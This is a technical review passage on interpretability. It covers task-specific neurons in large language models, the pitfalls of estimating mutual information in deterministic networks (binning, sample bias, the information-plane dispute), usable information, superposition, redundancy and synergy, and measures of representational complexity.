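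Some animal experiments also fit the theory. In one, certain neurons that track an animal's position encoded only position when rewards sometimes appeared in random places, though some places were more likely than others. In another, rewards appeared only in a few fixed places, and the neurons responded to a mixture of position and reward. A simulated network reproduced this, keeping position and reward separate until every room it encountered had fixed rewards.

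Because the theory requires exact reconstruction, it treats a very rare combination like a common one. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, the network ignored very rare combinations. Without the constraints, the neurons in the lit-pixel experiment mixed "what" and "where" even though the two were independent. The theory is therefore good evidence about networks whose training penalizes activity, but it gives little reason to expect separate neurons in a language model, whose training usually includes no such penalty.

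### Forty-six tasks in six language models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless found considerable separation between tasks. The researchers examined six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They grouped 46 tasks into language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. These four domains correspond to separate networks in the human brain, although many of the individual tasks have not been tested in human brain studies.

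Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers. For example, "the keys on the table" should be followed by "are", and "the key on the table" by "is". Attribution patching then estimates how much each neuron contributes to choosing the right answer:

attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient.

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the correct answer changes with the neuron's activation. A neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between the two prompts and affects the answer. The product of the gradient and the difference in activation approximates the effect of replacing the neuron's activation with its value on the other prompt, and one can calculate it for all the neurons at once instead of testing each one separately.

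Han and colleagues applied this to the neurons in the models' MLP blocks, which process each token separately, and listed the top 0.1 percent for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of neurons on both, divided by the number on at least one. To test the lists, they ran the model on a different task and replaced the activations of the listed neurons with their values on that task's alternative prompts.

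| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain (%) | Overlap with other domains (%) | Accuracy loss within domain (points) | Accuracy loss in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs of tasks | 46 | 12.9 | 3.0 | 25.9 | 2.5 |

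All six models showed the pattern. A clustering program that used only the overlaps sorted the tasks into four groups, which agreed with the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For social reasoning, the difference in accuracy loss was not statistically significant. Formal reasoning, which supplies about two thirds of the within-domain pairs, also accounts for much of the overall loss of 25.9 points. Weighting the four domains equally reduces that loss to 19.1 points, still far above the loss in other domains.

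An overlap of 12.9 percent means two tasks in the same domain share roughly 23 percent of the neurons on each list. Most of the neurons that matter for one task are therefore not on the list for a typical task in the same domain, so a domain is more like a set of partly overlapping groups than a single module. Tasks from different domains share only about 6 percent of each list, but the corresponding overlap is about 60 times that expected between random lists.

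### Could the tasks alone produce the pattern?

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words, so the overlap might reflect vocabulary instead of reasoning. To check this, Han and colleagues applied the same method to GPT-2, a much smaller model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 answered both prompts in a pair correctly 77 percent of the time on the language tasks, but no more than 9 percent of the time in the other domains. Guessing would give 25 percent. GPT-2 scored below that in the other domains because it tended to prefer the same answer for both prompts.

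In GPT-2, overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, compared with more than four times on average in the larger models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.6. The tasks and method therefore don't automatically produce four well-separated domains. Han and colleagues conclude that the separation depends on being able to do the tasks. But GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size and training, and it may represent the topics of the prompts less well. Comparing versions of one model from different stages of its training would better test whether separation develops as the model learns to do the tasks.

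The researchers also clustered the tasks by how similar their prompts were. These clusters matched the four domains much less closely than the clusters based on neurons, whose agreement with the domains was 0.78. Agreement was 0.39 using the meanings of whole sentences, 0.36 using word meanings, 0.12 using shared words and 0.04 using one of the language models' initial representations of the tokens. A regression still found an effect of domain after accounting for each kind of similarity, but the coefficient was 0.14 when it included sentence meaning, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other three. Some of the apparent effect of domain may therefore come from what the prompts are about.

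The prompt format may also contribute to the overlap between the physical tasks. Seven of the nine use the same template, with two solved examples followed by a new case. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that format affects which neurons a model relies on. Its neuron lists shared 67 percent of their neurons between two sets of multiple-choice questions and 61 percent between two sets of tasks that required a written answer, but only 35 percent between the two formats. Testing the same physical problems in several formats would show how much of the overlap comes from the template.

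### The neurons that the lists leave out

The 46 lists each contain 0.1 percent of the neurons, so together they cover at most 4.6 percent, and the overlap figures leave out at least 95 percent. Han and colleagues varied the length of the lists, which gives some idea of what happens further down the ranking. In the table, the overlaps are averages over the six models, and the losses are for one model, Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters.

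| Neurons listed for each task | Overlap within domains (%) | Overlap across domains (%) | Loss within domains (points) | Loss across domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8 | 2.4 | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9 | 3.0 | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1 | 10.2 | 43.0 | 16.6 |

The difference between domains remains statistically significant throughout, but the ratio of the overlaps falls from 5.4 to 1.4. Han and colleagues point out that longer lists are bound to overlap more, but random lists of 5 percent would overlap by only 2.6 percent, so length explains only part of the 10.2 percent overlap. The strongest contributors to a task are fairly specific to its domain, while weaker contributors are much more widely shared. The top 5 percent is not a self-contained module, since interfering with it lowers performance on tasks in other domains by almost 17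 points.

The size of the loss also depends on the replacement values. Values from the alternative prompt push the model towards the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues instead used each neuron's average activation, still in Qwen2.5-32B, the loss fell from 32.9 points to 8.0 on formal reasoning tasks and from 14.9 to 1.8 on physical reasoning tasks. Losses were larger within domains than across them for all three kinds of replacement value: those from the alternative prompt, averages and zero. The much smaller losses with averages mean that a model can do most of a task without the usual signals from its top 0.1 percent of neurons.

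Attribution patching also excludes some shared neurons by design. If every task depends on a neuron that detects the end of a question, that neuron will have the same activation on both prompts in a pair, so its attribution will be zero. The method finds only the neurons that distinguish one answer from another, and the answer depends on other neurons too.

Han and colleagues suggest that models develop separate neurons because this stops different kinds of reasoning from interfering with one another, both while processing a text and while learning. The training objective doesn't penalize active neurons, so saving energy can't be the reason. The interference explanation is plausible, but the experiments compare finished models and don't test it.

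### Assigning every neuron to a module

One way to avoid leaving neurons out is to assign each of them to a module. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, did this for three Qwen2.5 models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They recorded how active each neuron was on each of a collection of texts, then divided both the neurons and the texts into K groups, pairing each group of neurons with a group of texts. The program maximises

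L = ξ × B,

where ξ is the average activation of neurons on the texts paired with them, and B is a measure of balance that penalises very small modules. It moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest L, does the same for each text, and repeats until nothing moves.

With ten modules in the largest model, neurons were clearly most active on their own group of texts. The modules had recognisable topics such as programming, mathematics and writing. A linear classifier given only each module's average activity identified a text's category 75 percent of the time. This was only slightly better than the best standard clustering method, which reached 73 percent.

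The method assigns each neuron to exactly one module, even if the neuron is equally active on mathematics and code, so modules can't overlap. Yu and colleagues say they imposed this restriction to simplify the problem, and that each assignment represents a neuron's main function. Like other clustering methods, this one returns modules whether or not the network has any. The results are based on recorded activity, so they don't show whether a module is necessary for its topic.

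Han and colleagues allow neurons to be shared but rank only the strongest contributors, while Yu and colleagues include every neuron but rule out sharing. Neither approach measures how much sharing there is across the whole network.

### Studies that find weaker separation

Research that looks for everything a model needs for a task tends to find less separation. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five tested reasoning or knowledge. For each task, the researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that preserves at least 85 percent of the model's performance when all the other connections carry signals from an altered prompt.

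Circuits for different language-form tasks had a median overlap of 0.15 with each other and 0.11 with the reasoning or knowledge circuits. This difference is far smaller than the one Han and colleagues found for language. Every circuit included every MLP block in the model. The average circuit contained about 1 to 3 percent of the connections, but when Hanna and colleagues built circuits from whole components, they needed about a quarter of the model.

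A different test showed clearer separation. Hanna and colleagues ran one task using another task's circuit and measured the share of performance it recovered. The median was 0.11 between language-form tasks and 0.14 between the others, but 0.05 or less across the two groups. Clustering the tasks by these results put all the language-form tasks together. Two circuits can evidently share few connections and still support similar tasks, perhaps because they share the most important ones. Hanna and colleagues consider this test at least as valid as overlap, since overlap counts minor and crucial connections equally.

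Shared neurons can also hide specialised ones. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) listed the most influential 0.5 percent of neurons for each of seven tasks and found that some neurons were on all seven lists. In four of the models, ablating the neurons on one task's list lowered accuracy on that task and left it much the same on the others, but only after the researchers had removed the shared neurons from the lists.

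Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) report the strongest negative result in *Decodable But Not Detachable*. They measured each neuron's average activity on four groups of school and university subjects, including biomedicine and the humanities, in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. None of the 939,008 neurons had more than 60 percent of its total activity in one group. Setting the 2 percent of neurons most selective for a subject group to zero did at most 2.4 times as much damage within that group as in the others.

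The same method showed strong separation between English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. About 1 percent of neurons passed the 60 percent threshold, and ablating the neurons selective for one language did almost no damage to the others. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that separate neurons form only where the training texts use different tokens. Biology and physics texts share most of their vocabulary and grammar, unlike Chinese and English texts.

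This conclusion seems too strong, given that Han and colleagues found separation between reasoning tasks written mostly in English. The two studies use models of different sizes and divide the subject matter differently. They also select neurons differently, one by average activity and the other by estimated effect on the answer, and a neuron could be active on every subject but affect the answers in only one. *CRANE* (2026), a study of neurons for particular languages, warns that activity does not show that a neuron is necessary, and finds that neurons important for one language also help process others.

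The studies do agree that code and mathematics overlap. Han and colleagues found that the two share neurons, and in all three models tested by Armstrong and colleagues, ablating the neurons selective for code lowered scores on mathematics problems by 16 to 24 points more than ablating random neurons did. No neuron was reserved for any of the academic subjects, but a linear readout of the activations could still identify them with more than 85 percent accuracy.

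## Estimating information in continuous, deterministic networks

Closure, leakage, R and InfoM are easy to calculate for coins and clocks, which have only a few possible values. An activation can take a huge number of values, so researchers usually divide its range into intervals, called bins, and record only which bin each activation falls in.

The number of bins can determine the estimate. Suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1 and a unit copies it exactly, so Y = X. With two equal bins, X and Y share 1 bit. With 1,024 bins they share 10 bits, and with k bins they share log₂ k bits, which grows without limit as k increases. Noise would limit the information. For example, if Y differed from X by a random error of up to 0.05 in either direction, the estimate would approach 3.39 bits as the bins got smaller. Most trained networks have no such noise when they run, because the input determines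 every activation.

Coarse bins can also make a closed system look open. Suppose a clock hand starts at a random angle and moves a quarter turn at every step. If we record only which half of the dial it points to, its present half doesn't help predict its next half, so A* is 0. But its present and previous halves together determine the next one. The test that Krakauer and colleagues proposed therefore gives the hand a non-closure (nC) of at least 1 bit, although nothing outside affects it. The missing information is in the part of the hand's position that the bins discard. With four bins, the false non-closure disappears and A* is 2 bits. With 1,024 bins, A* is 10 bits.

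### Separating the system from the resolution

Martius and Olbrich (2018), in *Quantifying Emergent Behavior of Autonomous Robots*, met this problem when measuring the movements of simulated robots. They used the excess entropy, which is the information a system's past gives about its future. In a deterministic system, it grows by about D bits each time the bin width halves, where D is the dimension of the set of states that the system settles into. For the copied variable, D is 1. At bin width ε,

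excess entropy ≈ C_state + C_mem + D log₂(ε_D/ε),

where ε_D is the width at which this steady growth begins. C_state is the information in the system's state, and C_mem comes from dependence over longer stretches of time. In theory, neither depends on the bin width.

They tried this on the Lorenz system, a set of three equations whose solution never repeats and for which D is about 2.06. From a million values of one variable, they estimated a C_state of 0.68 nats and a C_mem of 1.86 nats. C_state was still 0.68 with a little noise in the simulation but dropped to 0 when they doubled the noise, because the estimated dimension fell well below 2.

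The formula also shows why comparing networks with one fixed bin width is risky. Doubling every activation has the same effect as halving the bin width, so the score rises by D bits even though the relations between the activations are unchanged.

### The information-plane dispute

The best-known argument about binning began in 2017, when Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby published measurements of small networks during training. They plotted each layer on an information plane, a graph of I(S;M), the information the layer's activations hold about the input, against the information those activations hold about the correct label. Both quantities rose at first, and then I(S;M) fell. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby interpreted the fall as compression, in which the network discards irrelevant details, and proposed that compression explains why deep networks do well on new data.

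Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment with tanh units and 30 bins and found the same rise and fall in I(S;M). With ReLU units, I(S;M) never fell. A single neuron with one input shows why. When its weight is small, tanh gives outputs near zero, which occupy few bins. A larger weight spreads the outputs over more bins, but a very large one pushes nearly all of them into the two end bins, near −1 and 1, so the estimate drops to about 1 bit. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so they keep spreading over more bins as the weight grows. If the input is continuous, the true information is infinite at every nonzero weight.

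Saxe and colleagues also found networks that generalised without compressing. The original theory attributed compression to the randomness of training on small batches, but compression appeared equally when they trained on all the data at every step.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explained in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the binned curves had been measuring clustering. With tanh or any other strictly increasing activation function, different inputs almost always produce different activations, even if the differences are tiny. The 4,096 equally likely inputs of the original experiment therefore give a true I(S;M) of 12 bits at every stage of training, and the measured curves approach this constant as the bins shrink. Coarser bins detect clustering because inputs of the same class come to have similar activations and end up in the same bins. This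 is a real and interesting change, but the network has not lost any information. A 2020 review, *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, called estimating I(S;M) in deterministic networks "problematic, if not futile".

The latest evidence comes from networks with binary hidden units, for which the information is finite without binning. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, trained 375 of these networks on four datasets. In most cases, I(S;M) ended at least 25 percent below its highest value, so real compression does occur. But more compressed networks did not consistently generalise better, and the relationship varied with the task, the architecture and the penalty on large weights. The evidence therefore does not support compression as a general explanation of generalisation.

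### Too few samples

Nothnagel and Geiger could analyse only narrow layers, because information estimates also go wrong when there are too few samples. The plug-in estimator uses observed frequencies in place of probabilities, and chance coincidences then look like dependence. For two independent variables with a and b states and N samples, it overestimates their mutual information by about

(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

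With ten bins per variable and 1,000 samples, the bias is 0.06 bits. Conditioning on a third variable with c states multiplies the bias by c, so ten states raise it to 0.58 bits. This affects nC, leakage and R, which are all conditional.

The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The table shows estimates from 1,000 samples of two groups of binary neurons. The neurons behave like independent fair coins, so the true value is always zero.

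| Neurons in each group | Joint states | Bias by the formula (bits) | Average estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 11.6 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 755 | 8.3 |

The formula works only when samples far outnumber joint states. Two groups of ten binary neurons can share at most 10 bits, so the formula's result of 755 bits is impossible. The actual estimate of 8.3 bits is also much too high, because many states occur only once in the sample and each of those appears to determine the state of the other group.

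Entropy estimates have the opposite bias. In a test with 1,000 samples, Nothnagel and Geiger found that the estimates were too low once there were seven or eight binary neurons, and that they levelled off at log₂ 1,000, just under 10 bits. They consider 10,000 images enough for a layer of about ten binary neurons.

### Do the errors cancel in R?

Marstaller and colleagues argue that R avoids the problem of resolution. Written as entropies,

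R = H(E,S) + H(M,S) − H(E,M,S) − H(S).

Rounding a continuous variable to n binary digits adds about n bits to its entropy. Each variable appears as often with a plus sign as with a minus sign, so these added bits cancel.

The argument assumes that E, M and S have a joint probability density, meaning that their combined values fill a volume instead of lying on a line or surface within it. A deterministic relation between the variables breaks this assumption. If M is an exact copy of E and S is unrelated, the values of E and M lie on a line, so when both are rounded to n digits, together they contribute n bits to H(E,M,S) instead of 2n. R then equals n, which grows without limit, as it did for the copied variable.

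Uneven rounding can also make R positive when there is no representation. A camera with no memory has M = S = E and an R of 0. Rounding E and M to three binary digits but S to one raises R to 2 bits.

The values Marstaller and colleagues published can't diverge, because their description of the environment has only four bits. Apart from sampling error, rounding the neural network's internal units to 0 or 1 could only have lowered its R.

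### Labels, noise and better estimators

One remedy is therefore to describe the world with a few coarse labels. Relay information also does this, using ten equally likely digits, so it is at most 3.32 bits and measures how far the activations determine the label. But if every image has distinct activations, they contain all the label information in the image, even in a network with random weights. The plug-in estimate is then also useless, because it gives the full 3.32 bits even for shuffled labels.

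Goldfeld and colleagues instead added random noise to every hidden neuron, both during and after training. I(S;M) then measures how well one can tell inputs apart despite the noise. Modest noise barely affected accuracy. A digit classifier made 50 errors without noise, 51 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 2,200 with 0.5. In a small tanh network, the information still fell as clusters tightened. When the weights were constrained, the information no longer fell, and accuracy was 98 percent instead of 97. The method needs many samples. For one small network, the theory required 4 billion, though 4 million were enough in practice. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (Adilova, Geiger and Fischer, 2023) shows that dropout also makes the information finite if its noise is continuous.

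Noise added only for the measurement is as arbitrary as a bin width. Rescaling a ReLU unit can make its activation ten times as large without changing the network's output, but this raises the information measured with the same noise by up to 3.3 bits.

Better estimators address the shortage of samples. Nearest-neighbour methods use the distances between samples, which is like letting the bin size adapt to the data. Many neural estimators train a network to distinguish real pairs of values from shuffled ones. Both kinds estimate the true mutual information, so they can't make I(S;M) informative in a deterministic network, where the true value is infinite or constant. They can help with finite quantities, such as the information shared by two groups of units whose joint activations have a density.

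*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) tested several estimators on data with known mutual information and found that none was best in every case. One nearest-neighbour method was accurate to within 0.01 nats on 16-number summaries of photographs, but could not finish within the time limit on raw images of digits. A neural estimator finished on those images, but was off by 2.3 nats when the true value was 5 nats.

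Every method's estimates levelled off when the true information was high, partly for numerical reasons. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.999999 share only 9.5 bits, and beyond that, tiny errors in the correlation cause large errors in the estimated information. Estimates can also change when the true information does not. In one test with 128 nats of information, an estimator based on diffusion models recovered about 100 from Gaussian data but only 50 after a one-to-one transformation of each variable.

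Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, are more optimistic about neural estimators, provided that the shared information comes from a few underlying variables. With ten such variables behind two sets of 500 measurements, they recovered the true 4 bits from 256 samples, but with 500 underlying variables, even 100,000 samples were not enough. They recommend repeating the estimate on smaller and smaller subsets of the data, extrapolating to an infinite sample if the trend is linear, and reporting failure if it isn't. On pairs of noisy digit images that shared only their label, this procedure gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, close to the true 3.32. The check is useful because a researcher studying a network usually doesn't know the number of underlying variables in advance.

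### Information that a limited decoder can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, change the quantity itself. They choose a family V of decoders, such as all linear ones, and define the usable information that M gives about Y as

I_V(M → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|M).

H_V(Y|M) is the lowest average of log₂(1/p) that any decoder in the family V can achieve, where p is the probability the decoder gives to the correct value of Y after seeing M. H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the decoder doesn't see M. If V contains every possible decoder, usable information equals mutual information. Usable information is easier to estimate when V is limited, and Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the error that typically shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples.

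Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. An encrypted message and its decrypted version contain the same information, but most readers can use only the decrypted version. A network similarly makes information more usable when it turns pixels into features. Suppose S is the results of two independent fair coin flips, E is their XOR, and a hidden unit M computes E.

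| Information about E (bits) | Mutual information | Usable by a linear decoder |
|---|---|---|
| From the input S | 1 | 0 |
| From the hidden unit M | 1 | 1 |
| From M when S is known | 0 | 1 |

The mutual information in the bottom row is R, which is always zero in a feed-forward network. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines usable conditional information in general. The usable version of R in this row is 1 bit because the network has done a calculation that a linear decoder can't do. The usable version therefore measures useful processing as well as memory, and a researcher who wants to measure only memory would need to separate the two.

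The result depends on the decoder. Almudévar and Ortega show that two representations can look different to a limited decoder and identical to a more flexible one. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) tests how much this matters in image classifiers by measuring what share of the variation in each convolutional layer's input a decoder can reconstruct from the layer's output. Among layers with filters wider than one pixel, a linear decoder recovered nearly everything at the first layer but only 10 to 40 percent at the last in seven of nine networks. More flexible decoders recovered more wherever a layer had fewer outputs than it needed to preserve its input. But in 18 of 20 comparisons between a trained layer and a random one, the linear decoder and the most flexible one gave the same result about which layer preserved more.

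Comparisons between layers may therefore be more reliable than the estimated amounts of information. The choice of decoder is still somewhat arbitrary, but it can have a clearer purpose than the choice of bin width. For example, a researcher who wants to find out what information the next layer can use can choose decoders that perform the same kind of calculation as that layer.

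## Representations spread over many neurons

Analyzing neurons one at a time can be misleading, even when the calculation is exact. In a distributed representation, each piece of information is spread over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent several pieces. This can happen for four reasons. The factors may lie along directions that don't line up with individual neurons, the network may store more features than it has neurons, several neurons may hold the same information, or only a combination of neurons may hold it. Changing the axes completely solves the first problem, but solves the others only partly or not at all.

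### Factors at an angle to the neurons

The rotated neurons described earlier have activations x + y and x − y, where x and y are independent factors, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The two neurons share 1 bit of information, which is whether x and y agree. Each neuron carries half a bit of information about x and half a bit about y, so InfoM gives the pair the lowest possible score.

Ablation fails in the same way. The later part of a network can recover x as half the sum of the two activations and y as half their difference. If a researcher sets the first neuron to zero, its average value, the network still recovers both factors correctly when they differ but gets 0 for both when they agree. Removing either neuron therefore damages both factors equally, even though the sum and the difference are separate axes, one for each factor. Ablating along one of those axes removes one factor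 and leaves the other intact.

Finding the right axes is harder. The two neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance however one rotates them, so correlations can't identify the axes. Mutual information can help, since it falls from 1 bit to 0 on the correct axes. But if the factors x and y were independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, x + y and x − y would be independent too. Rotating the neurons further would then not reduce their mutual information, even though each neuron would still hold half a bit of information about each factor. Choosing the axes in that case would require a list of the factors.

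A search with such a list can instead succeed too easily. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, some direction will separate almost any two groups of inputs, however arbitrary, if the groups total no more than 1,000 inputs. Axes that separate two tasks are good evidence only if they also separate them on inputs not used to find the axes.

### More features than neurons

With superposition, no change of axes can give every feature its own axis. For example, two neurons can represent three features by giving each feature a direction in the plane of the two activations, 120 degrees from the others. An active feature adds a vector of length 1 in its direction. The network reads a feature by projecting the activations onto that feature's direction and applying a ReLU, which turns negative values into 0.

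| Features active | Reading of each active feature | Reading of each inactive feature |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0 |
| Two | 0.5 | 0 |
| Three | 0 | (none) |

The readings are correct when one feature is active and half the correct size when two are. When all three are active, their directions cancel, leaving the neurons in the same state as when none is active. The scheme therefore suits features that rarely occur together. If each feature is active on 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only 0.03 percent of inputs, compared with 50 percent if each is active on half of inputs.

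To respond to one feature and ignore the other two, an axis would have to be perpendicular to both of the others, but no axis in a plane is perpendicular to two different directions. The network can separate the features only because it has a ReLU and the features are rarely active together. Measures based on neurons show the features as entangled. With one neuron along the first feature's direction and exactly one feature active at a time, InfoM is 0.23.

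Larger layers can hold far more features than they have neurons, as long as few are active at once. A space of 1,000 dimensions has at most 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.03, where 0 is perpendicular and 1 is identical. If ten other features are active, their combined interference with a reading is typically about 0.1.

In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic and their collaborators showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks learn to do this. They trained networks to compress features into fewer neurons and then restore them with ReLU units. When features were often active, the networks gave each of the most important ones its own perpendicular direction and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, the networks kept more of them in overlapping directions. At one setting, a network stored five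 features in two neurons, in directions that pointed to the corners of a pentagon.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Liu, Liu and Gore found that when superposition was strong in their version of the toy model, the error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions. They found a similar pattern in open language models, which suggests that superposition is part of how these models work too. Superposition isn't universal, though. The transformers that tracked five independent hidden processes represented their beliefs about them in perpendicular subspaces, so a change of axes is enough to separate those beliefs.

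### Copies of the same information

If two neurons each hold everything the network needs for some output, ablating either one changes nothing. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) includes this case in a test network of 24 components whose roles were known in advance. It measures the consequence of an intervention as

consequence = ⟨(p₀ − p_I)²⟩ / Var(p₀),

where p₀ is the probability that the intact network gives to one of its two answers, p_I is the probability after the intervention, and the brackets denote an average over inputs. Removing one member of a redundant module had little consequence, while removing both disabled the module. The network also had a component with a spare that normally stood idle. Removing this component did have a consequence, but the experimenter could restore the function by switching in the spare.

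To detect redundancy, one can remove two units separately and then together, and compare the damage. In the table, 1 means the output is completely lost.

| How two units support an output | Damage from removing either | Damage from removing both | Excess over the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Testing pairs finds only pairs of copies, however. With three copies, removing any two still changes nothing.

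Redundancy also means that a search for modules can have more than one correct answer. Hintze and Adami imagine ten neurons in which three jointly carry the information from input to output, and two others carry the same information between them. Their search removes the least useful neuron at each step. Once only these five remain, removing any one of them loses no information, so the next removal is arbitrary. If the search removes one of the three, it identifies the pair as the module, and if it removes one of the pair, it identifies the three.

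The search could follow every such branch, but this would take much more computation. Hintze and Adami did not try this because they expected redundant sets to be uncommon. Their results give some reason to doubt this expectation, since many relaying neurons in the network they trained on all ten digits were individually dispensable. Even in the network they built from ten separate detectors, one neuron that seemed to relay information about the digit 1 was entirely redundant.

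### Information in a combination

Synergy causes the opposite error, because a neuron can carry no information on its own and still be indispensable. This also happens in networks not designed to show it. Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2021), in *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, evolved networks of logic gates that received a random bit at every step and had to repeat it after delays of one, three, five, seven and eight steps. Each network had eight memory nodes and five outputs. After 40,000 generations, 100 of 250 runs had produced a perfect network.

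For each output, they looked for the smallest set of memory nodes that fully determined it, and called the size of this set the fragmentation. In some perfect networks, every output had a fragmentation of 1, so the simplest solution was available. In another, one output depended on two nodes that each held 0 bits about it. The mechanism was as follows:

1. One node receives a bit, x, and passes it to a second node.
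2. A third node stores the XOR of x and the next bit, z, while the second node now holds z.
3. The output takes the XOR of the second and third nodes. The two copies of z cancel, leaving x.

The only effect of this is a delay. A network could produce the same delay by passing x from node to node, but Bohm and colleagues report that the roundabout method was not rare. In another network, an output had a fragmentation of 3. Adding up the information in single nodes would give zero for these outputs, even though the network never makes a mistake.

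The number of sets to check doubles with every extra node. Starting with the smallest sets saves time if a small one is enough, but when the information is highly fragmented, the search has to check nearly every set.

### Representational complexity

Fragmentation is a single number for the smallest sufficient set, even if most of the information is available from fewer neurons. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, take an average instead. They use partial information decomposition, which extends Williams and Beer's split into redundant, unique and synergistic information to any number of neurons. For each piece of information α about a label Y, let Π_α be its size in bits and m_α the smallest number of neurons from which someone could obtain it. Representational complexity is

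C = Σ_α Π_α m_α / I(M;Y).

For example, a piece that is available either from neuron 3 alone or from neurons 1 and 2 together has an m of 1. If every piece is available from some single neuron, C is 1. If every piece requires all the neurons, C equals the number of neurons. Ehrlich and colleagues calculate C for several simple codes.

| How the neurons represent the label | C |
|---|---|
| Four labels, with one neuron for each | 1 |
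| Four labels as two binary digits, with two neurons for each digit | 1.21 |
| Sixteen labels as four binary digits, with one neuron for each digit | 1.67 |
| Whether exactly one of two neurons is high (XOR) | 1.89 |
| Whether an odd number of three neurons are high | 2.83 |

The XOR value is slightly below 2 because the paper's definition of redundancy differs from Williams and Beer's. The third row also depends on a disputed choice. Each neuron there provides an independent digit, so one could argue that all the information is available from single neurons and C should be 1.

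Because of the same choice, C does not measure separability. If the label is the pair of factors x and y, and each factor has its own neuron, Williams and Beer's definition gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, so C is 1.5. For the neurons x + y and x − y, it gives 1 bit of redundancy, half a bit unique to each neuron and no synergy, so C is 1, and the code that mixes the factors is simpler by this version of the measure.

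Ehrlich and colleagues applied C to small classifiers whose activations could take only eight values, both in training and in use, so that the information was finite. Their digit classifier had three successive layers of five neurons. Averaged over 20 training runs, C fell during training and from each of these layers to the next. C ended close to 1 in the last layers of a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Training seems to let information about the label be read from fewer neurons at a time in these networks, at least on the training images. Another measure of synergy, by Reing and colleagues, also fell early in training but did not fall from layer to layer.

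A full calculation is impractical for larger layers because the number of possible pieces of information rises from 7,579 for five neurons to more than 7.8 million for six. Sampling five neurons from a larger layer can underestimate C by missing synergy among larger groups, or overestimate it by counting information as synergy when a neuron outside the sample also holds it. Treating groups of d neurons as single units is safer, since Ehrlich and colleagues prove that the true C is between the result and d times the result. This range is informative for pairs, but for 1,000 neurons in five groups of 200, the upper limit is 200 times the lower one.

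### Smearedness

In their study of networks evolved to catch or avoid falling blocks, Hintze and colleagues describe information as "smeared" when nodes hold several concepts each and concepts extend over several nodes. They begin by dividing up R, the information about the world beyond what the sensors show. For concept i and node j,

R_ij = I(E_i;M_j|S),

where E_i is the block's size, its direction of movement or its location to the left or right. These values form the representation matrix, with a row for each concept and a column for each node.

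To score a node, they compare its concepts in pairs and add up the smaller value from each pair. Suppose a node has 0.2 bits about direction, 0.5 about location and 0.3 about size. The smaller values are 0.2 for direction and location, 0.2 for direction and size, and 0.3 for location and size, so the node scores 0.7. A node with information about only one concept scores 0. One can apply the same procedure to the columns or the rows of the matrix:

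overlap within nodes = Σ_j Σ_{i<k} min(R_ij, R_kj),

overlap across nodes = Σ_i Σ_{j<l} min(R_ij, R_il).

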